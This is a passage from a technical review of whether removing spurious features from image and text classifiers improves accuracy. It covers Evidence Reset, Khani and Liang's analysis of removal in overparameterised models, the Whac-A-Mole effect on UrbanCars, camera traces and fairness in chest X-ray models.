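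The table gives the results in percent, averaged over the two kinds of network.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8 | 96.8 | 47.7 |
| Cue removed from the image | 85.7 | 94.1 | 63.8 |
| Reset at the best fixed layer | 91.4 | 96.0 | 73.9 |
| Reset at a layer chosen for each image | 93.8 | 96.3 | 77.3 |
| Training for the worst group | 91.0 | 95.0 | 68.9 |
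| Readout refitted to balanced data | 89.8 | 96.1 | 66.2 |

The method in the second row comes closest to a pure test of premise 5, because it edits the images without changing the network. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 10 points, but accuracy on birds with their usual background fell from 98.1% to 93.0%, and worst-group accuracy was still lower than with either kind of group-balanced training.

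Evidence Reset did better, but unlike plain ablation, it needs a mask of the cue for every new picture and training pairs in which only the cue has been changed. For Waterbirds, a mask of the background also shows where the bird is. This helps a great deal, since the biased ResNet-50 of Kirichenko and colleagues reached 93.7% accuracy on its worst group when the birds were simply placed on plain grey.

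Wang and Lu's own tests suggest that the reset module gains little from learning to classify birds itself, which it could do because it trains on the labels. Averaged over both datasets and both networks, worst-group accuracy was 84.9% without the labels and 85.6% with the full method. The choice of layer mattered more. A version that had the same masks and pairs, but learned to choose layers without the withdrawability measurements, scored 82.9%, hardly better than the 82.7% for the best fixed layer. Resetting at a late layer clearly hurt accuracy. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, a reset at 50% of the network's depth gave 90.3%, and one at 92% gave 81.9%.

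Two results from a separate test of inaccurate masks make the headline figures less secure. With an accurate mask, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.4%, which is hard to reconcile with 93.8%. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, Evidence Reset did worse than training for the worst group. Masks that missed 40% of the background left part of the shortcut in place and lowered accuracy to 70.7%, whereas masks enlarged by up to 40% erased too much but lowered it only to 80.9%.

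The UrbanCars figures for removal also can't be compared with the others. The 77.3% matches the average of two scores, one for correcting the background and one for correcting the object. Each score merges groups that differ only in the other shortcut, which can raise the lowest group accuracy but never reduce it. When the lowest accuracy is taken over all eight combinations of car, background and object, correcting the background alone gave 68.1% and correcting the object alone gave 65.8%, about the same as the group-balanced methods. Correcting both in turn gave 80.1%.

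### Changing the weights instead

The alternatives change some or all of the network's weights. Training for the worst group requires a background label for every training image, but refitting the readout requires these labels only for a small balanced set.

NeuronTune, from Zheng and colleagues, suppresses the activations that mark misclassified examples while retraining the last layer, so it needs no background labels. Like SHIFT with a retrained last layer, it lets that layer adapt to the missing features, so its success would not support premise 5.

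The penalty that Fel and colleagues apply during training requires someone to supply the unwanted direction. It worked even when the background always matched the bird. Group balancing is impossible in that case because two of the four groups are empty. This is probably the strongest argument for specifying which feature a network should ignore, rather than having it learn this from examples.

Explanation-guided training uses heat maps of the pixels or patches that a prediction depends on. Kuhn and colleagues describe MaskTune, which masks the parts of each image that the classifier used and continues training so that it has to use other parts. MaskTune needs no labels for the shortcut, but it cannot distinguish shortcuts from relevant features. If the classifier was already using the bird in a photo, masking the bird would push it towards using the background. Wang and Lu's Concept-Guided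 Fine-Tuning avoids this by training a vision transformer to base its predictions on regions that match named concepts, but someone or something has to name the right concepts (premise 3).

### Removal and group balancing with the same information

Removal and group-balanced training use different information in all of these experiments. In Wang and Lu's comparison, Evidence Reset used masks and pairs of pictures, while the group-balanced methods used only group labels. Wang and Lu acknowledge this difference and base their main claim on comparisons between versions of Evidence Reset.

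Each Waterbirds training picture is paired with one that shows the same bird on the opposite kind of background. In the combined set, bird and background are exactly independent, so one could fine-tune an ordinary classifier on it. That classifier would need no mask or reset module when in use. Wang and Lu did not include this comparison. The nearest available figure is the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached after training on pictures with independent backgrounds. Evidence Reset reached 93.1% with the same kind of network. The two numbers come from separate experiments and are too close to show that either approach is better.

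Differences in ordinary fine-tuning can change accuracy by more than this. Wang and Lu report a worst-group accuracy of 77.0% on Waterbirds for a ViT-B/16 with standard training, whereas Kuhn and colleagues found more than 90% for the same architecture, also pretrained on ImageNet. If the higher figure is typical of a well-tuned transformer, removing features could not have improved worst-group accuracy much.

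The evidence doesn't show that removing features at inference time matches group-balanced training when both have the same information. On Waterbirds, editing the picture and leaving the network unchanged did worse (85.7%) than training for the worst group (91.0%). A trained reset module may close that gap, but the data needed to train it would also be enough to train a balanced classifier.

With the network unchanged, dropping patches beat a readout fitted to balanced groups by 1.7 points on the skin lesions and 38.3 on the knee X-rays, where exceptions to the shortcut are extremely rare, but it was 5.3 points behind on the watermarks. The readout may have gained so little on the lesions and X-rays because it had so few images to learn from. The validation set for the skin lesions is a tenth of the size of the training set and has similar proportions, so it should contain about one malignant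 lesion with a bandage, which would limit the balanced groups to roughly 4 images in total. For the X-rays, the validation set should contain about five exceptions, which would allow roughly 20 images. Dropping patches uses every image that shows the shortcut, whichever class it belongs to.

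## When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Most of the test sets so far were designed to break the link between shortcut and label. In the balanced set of professors and nurses, for example, gender does not predict profession. This design guarantees the second half of premise 1, that the feature's link to the label fails on the new data. On other data the link may only weaken, or not change at all, and a classifier that ignores the feature loses useful evidence.

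### How far the link has to weaken

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and a classifier uses two cues that are independent given the label: the bird's shape and the background. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and in the training data the background does so 95% of the time. In the logistic model of Alavi, shape shifts the weighted sum by log(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2 and the background shifts it by log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. The best rule for the training data therefore follows the background whenever the two cues disagree, and is 95% accurate.

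Without the background, the classifier follows the shape and is right 90% of the time, so removing the background lowers accuracy by 5 points on data like the training data. As with the colour in Colored MNIST, removal improves accuracy on new data only if the background is right less often than the shape there, which means that $q$, the probability that the background is right on the new data, must be below 90%.

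| Background right in training | Background right on new data | Accuracy with background | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 85% | Any value | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, the link has weakened, but removing the background still lowers accuracy. In the last row, the background shifts the sum by only 1.7, so the classifier already follows the shape whenever the cues disagree. Removing the background would change the classifier's confidence but none of its predictions.

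Shortcuts that are harmless alone can matter together. If a watermark is also right 85% of the time in training, independently of the background, the two shortcuts outweigh the shape when they agree. The best rule then follows the majority of the three cues and is right 95.2% of the time. If each shortcut is right with probability $q$ on new data, this rule's accuracy is $1.8q - 0.8q^2$, which falls below the shape's 90% only when $q$ is below 75%. When $q$ is 80%, removing both shortcuts would lower accuracy from 92.8% to 90%.

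An engineer who can detect both cues in the original example could estimate $q$ without labels. Shape and background agree in a fraction $0.1 + 0.8q$ of the photographs, which is 86% in training and 82% at the break-even point. If they agree in fewer than 82% of the new photographs, removing the background cue should help. This works only if the shape is still right 90% of the time and the cues are still independent given the label.

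Real classifiers show the same trade-off. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* compares standard training with invariant risk minimisation for linear readouts on a frozen language model, using three text datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut. In two of these, the shortcut agreed with the label for 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test data. Discarding the shortcut lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data and raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points on the test data. A complete reversal is the most favourable test for discarding a shortcut, and a milder shift would give smaller gains or none.

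Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy much more when the core feature is hard to learn. Alavi trained image networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs, using pictures with four artificial cues that each matched the correct label 95% of the time. Accuracy was 99.2% on similar pictures and zero on the worst group. Randomising all four cues during training raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. But the networks can reach only about 73% using the animals alone, so accuracy on pictures like the original ones falls by roughly 26 points.

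### Why removal can hurt even when the core features are enough

In the bird example, the background helped because the shape sometimes indicated the wrong class. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can also lower accuracy because there is too little training data, even when the core features determine the target exactly and the removal leaves them intact.

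Khani and Liang study a linear regression with $d$ core features $\mathbf z$. The target is $y = \boldsymbol\theta^\top\mathbf z$ and the spurious feature is $s = \boldsymbol\beta^\top\mathbf z$, so $s$ adds no information to $\mathbf z$. The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in such models. Khani and Liang compare a full model, which uses $\mathbf z$ and $s$, with a core model, which uses only $\mathbf z$.

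Suppose there are two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with target $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and spurious feature $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $\mathbf z = (1, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. The core model learns $2z_1$, whose squared weights sum to 4. The full model learns $z_1 + s$, whose squared weights sum to 2. Since $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, the full model predicts $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

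The training example contains no information about $z_2$. The core model gives it a weight of 0, while the full model in effect gives it a weight of $\alpha$. The correct weight is 2. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, the full model's weight is closer to the correct one, so removing $s$ increases the error.

For the general case, let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover, and let $\boldsymbol\theta_\perp$ and $\boldsymbol\beta_\perp$ be the parts of $\boldsymbol\theta$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$ outside those directions. The full model gives $s$ the weight

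$$\hat w = \frac{\boldsymbol\theta^\top\Pi\boldsymbol\beta}{1+\boldsymbol\beta^\top\Pi\boldsymbol\beta}$$

and removing $s$ changes the mean squared error by

$$2\hat w\,\boldsymbol\theta_\perp^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma\,\boldsymbol\beta_\perp - \hat w^2\,\boldsymbol\beta_\perp^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma\,\boldsymbol\beta_\perp$$

where $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ is the average of $\mathbf z\mathbf z^\top$ over the test inputs. Removal hurts when this is positive. That requires the spurious feature to be related to the target in the unseen directions with the same sign as in the seen ones, and its weight must not be so large that the prediction overshoots.

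Because $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ differs between groups, removing the same feature can help one group and hurt another. With three core features, suppose the correct weights are (2, 2, 2) and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. After training on the same kind of example, the core model's weights are (2, 0, 0) and the full model's are effectively (2, 2, −2). The full model is exactly right for inputs that vary only in $z_1$ and $z_2$, but it does worse than the core model for inputs that vary mostly in $z_3$.

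Khani and Liang also prove that the values of $s$ and $y$ in the training and test data are generally not enough to tell whether removal will help. Removal can raise the error even if $s$ and $y$ are independent in both datasets. This limits the break-even rule, under which the shortcut's reliability on the new data determines whether removal helps. The rule applies to a classifier with the best weights for its training distribution, and a model can approach those weights only with plenty of data.

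### Who gains and who loses

Khani and Liang then tested nonlinear networks on two image tasks, with only 1,000 labelled examples for each. In the first, the network must identify the left digit in an image of two handwritten digits. The spurious feature is the class of the right digit, which matches the left one about 90% of the time. In the second, the network must tell whether a celebrity in CelebA is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they are wearing earrings. The full model received the spurious feature as an extra input, and the core model did not.

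| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with feature | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| No lipstick or earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy slightly, from 92.7% to 92.1% for the digits and from 83.5% to 82.5% for the celebrities, but accuracy changed much more within groups. Because the average changes were small, a fairly small shift in the data would reverse the result. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, removal would raise average accuracy once the digits differed in about 14% of images instead of 10%. For the celebrities, about 40% of photographs, instead of 32%, would have to show lipstick without earrings or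 earrings without lipstick.

In a third task, detecting toxic comments, the spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black". Replacing these terms with a placeholder lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy on non-toxic comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40. With the placeholder, the classifier no longer treats the word as a sign of abuse, so it misses much of the abuse that uses it.

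More training data reduced the accuracy loss in the digit task, as the theory predicts. The proposed remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled data instead. The full model first labels a large unlabelled dataset, and a new model then learns from these labels and the original ones without access to the spurious feature. In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes the same predictions as the full model. In the experiments, robust self-training recovered all of the lost average accuracy in the digit task, most of it in the celebrity task and about half in the comment task.

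The new model recovers the lost accuracy by learning to infer the spurious feature from the other inputs. It is robust to wrong values supplied for that feature, but not necessarily to a change in how often earrings and lipstick occur together. On differing digits, its accuracy was 56.7%, closer to the full model's 53.4% than to the core model's 64.1%. On celebrities wearing earrings but no lipstick, it did almost as well as the core model.

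### Removal before training and ablation after it

An ablated model keeps the weights it learned with the spurious feature, so it can differ from the core model, which was trained without that feature. In the case with a single training example, the full model predicts $z_1 + s$. Setting $s$ to zero leaves $z_1$, which gives 1 for the training example instead of the correct 2. Setting $s$ to its training average of 1 corrects that prediction, but the model then predicts 3 instead of 4 for $\mathbf z = (2, 0)$. The core model predicts both correctly.

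Like the core model, the ablated model loses any help the spurious feature gave in unseen directions. It also loses the part of the prediction that the full model had assigned to $s$ in the directions covered by the training data. Khani and Liang's results concern removal before training, so ablation without retraining may perform worse than they suggest. Refitting the readout after ablation can repair the loss in the directions covered by the training data, but not the loss in unseen directions.

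### Removing one of several shortcuts

Removing one shortcut can also make the model rely more on another. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They tested it on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are correlated with the type of car. The table gives accuracy in percent, computed from the gaps they report, for methods that had labels for one or both shortcuts. "Training for the worst group" is the method of Sagawa and colleagues.

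| Method | Training proportions | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Training for the worst group, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Training for the worst group, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Resampling to balance groups, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
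| Readout refitted, background labels | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Training for the worst group, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

Every method that used labels for only one shortcut did worse than standard training when the other shortcut was misleading. The fourth row shows the largest drop, where balancing the data for the object cut accuracy on cars with an unusual background from 82.3% to 32.9%. Refitting only the readout lowered accuracy the least.

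One possible reason that removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy is that the model gives more weight to the remaining shortcut. In an example from Khani and Liang with two spurious features, training without the second raises the weight on the first from 2/3 to 1. They saw a related effect in CelebA, where a model trained without hair colour as an input was more sensitive to earrings.

The other mechanism, which Alavi describes, needs no change in the remaining weights, so it is the only one of the two that applies to ablation in a network with fixed weights. Suppose the car's shape is right 90% of the time, and the background and object are each right 95% of the time. The shape then shifts the classifier's summed log-odds by 2.2, and each shortcut shifts them by 2.9. For a city car with a country background and a city object, the two shortcuts cancel out, and the shape decides correctly.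 Without the object, the background outweighs the shape by 0.7, and the classifier gets the car wrong.

The same model also predicts that removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy. The last column of the UrbanCars table is consistent with this, since every method improved on the 28.4% of standard training. Alavi tested the prediction on composite photographs of birds with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised.

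Higher worst-group accuracy helps little if the new data come mostly from groups whose accuracy fell. In another of Alavi's experiments, the pictures contained eight artificial shortcuts and training randomised four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four could mislead the model. Ablating the one shortcut that has been found is therefore likely to lower accuracy wherever an undiscovered shortcut suggests the wrong label.

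### Watermarks in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, where the shortcuts occur naturally. Many of its carton pictures have Chinese watermarks naming carton factories or their staff. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture, an ordinary ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

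The researchers then retrained the readout on pictures with altered watermarks, textures or backgrounds. Altering the watermarks reduced the accuracy drop from 25.4 to 5.8 points. Altering the textures made the network rely less on texture, but increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. Altering the backgrounds also increased this boost.

This is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so a 6-point difference for cartons amounts to three pictures. Most of the other increases were also small. For example, altering the watermarks raised measured reliance on backgrounds from 5.19 to 5.34 points.

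Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate readout for each kind of altered picture. Another classifier estimates which kind of shift a new picture shows and weights the readouts accordingly. The method did best in the UrbanCars table, and on ImageNet it reduced all three kinds of shortcut reliance. It doesn't need shortcut labels for individual pictures, but someone has to know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them.

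### Camera and compression traces

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies cues that people can hardly see. A camera and the software that processes its pictures leave faint traces in the pixels, and these correlate with what the pictures show. For instance, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, the association between the object class and the JPEG compression settings is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet networks trained on ImageNet encode these settings, and changing them can alter what the networks recognise.

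To reduce this sensitivity in a trained network, the researchers kept its weights fixed and added one linear layer after its representation. They trained this layer against a classifier that predicted the JPEG settings, while keeping the new representation close to the old one. They then tested several widely used networks on three variants of ImageNet, one each of artificially corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and sketches. None of these variants was designed to reverse the link between compression and class.

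The added layer improved accuracy in many cases, sometimes considerably. The gains were largest for the networks most sensitive to the traces, such as CLIP and other models trained on captioned pictures. The layer sometimes lowered accuracy in less sensitive networks such as DINOv2. This fits premise 1, because removing a feature that the network hardly uses can help only a little and may still do harm.

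The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 with extra colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion. Its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on the corrupted photographs, from 34.5% to 37.7% on the renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on the sketches, but fell by about one point on ordinary pictures. These gains may have little to do with compression traces, because learning to do without colour should help with sketches anyway. The added layer is better evidence because it targeted only the JPEG settings.

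Stojnić and colleagues note that their results contradict the Whac-A-Mole pattern. Reducing sensitivity to compression also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera make, probably because all these traces consist of similar fine pixel detail, so the network treats them partly as one cue. The background and the second object in UrbanCars are separate, so a network can drop one and keep the other.

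### Medical images from other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks to detect four conditions in chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on five other collections combined, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The suspected shortcuts were the patient's age, sex and race. The researchers mainly measured a fairness gap rather than accuracy. This gap is the difference between two groups of patients in how often the network misses a disease or wrongly declares someone healthy.

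Standard networks encoded these attributes and had gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Networks that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps. Methods that remove or counteract the shortcut closed the gaps on the Boston data with little loss of overall performance. In declaring an X-ray normal, however, fairer networks were less evenly calibrated across groups and did worse on two other performance measures.

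The fairness did not reliably carry over to the other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of condition and attribute, the correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98, and was negative in five. One reason is that a shift can affect groups differently. A standard network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly classified women and men there as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men.

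Among networks that performed acceptably in Boston, those whose representations encoded the least information about the patient's group had smaller fairness gaps at the other hospitals than those with the smallest gaps in Boston. The most successful method was DANN, which trains a network so that a second classifier cannot recover the attribute from its representation. This is one of the few results that support removing an attribute from the representation under a natural shift. However, it concerns fairness, and Yang and colleagues do not show that removal made diagnoses more accurate overall. DANN also changes the whole network during training, so it is not a test of ablation.

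The authors add that removing an attribute would be wrong where it has a real effect on the disease, as sex has on breast cancer. The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, across five international datasets, a leading chest X-ray model encoded patients' race and other attributes and missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients.

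### Other natural shifts

The closest test for text is Fomin's, which evaluated detectors of malicious prompts on a dataset left out of their training. The cues in that dataset had not been deliberately made misleading. Fomin tried seven remedies, including DANN and reweighting the examples, and none closed the gap. The best, ablating SAE latents, raised performance by 0.7 points. The worst, projecting out the directions that identify the dataset, lowered it by 1.75 points because those directions overlap with the ones that identify malicious prompts.

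DANN also has a mixed record in another common use, which is making training data and unlabelled new data indistinguishable in the representation rather than hiding a particular attribute. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that most existing methods for adapting to new data did poorly on three benchmarks with spurious correlations, and some did worse than standard training. It explains that matching the overall distributions can align the backgrounds or colours of the two datasets instead of the objects.

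Broader comparisons give little reason to expect large gains on natural shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes two. DomainBed compared 14 training methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions and found that most earlier reported improvements came from inconsistent evaluation. WILDS used ten datasets from real applications, such as satellite images and tissue samples, and found large drops in accuracy even for methods that excel on artificial tasks. These comparisons cover training methods, not ablation. Part of such a drop may also come from causes other than shortcuts, such as feature contamination or a core feature that looks different in the new data. Removing a spurious feature would not fix that part.
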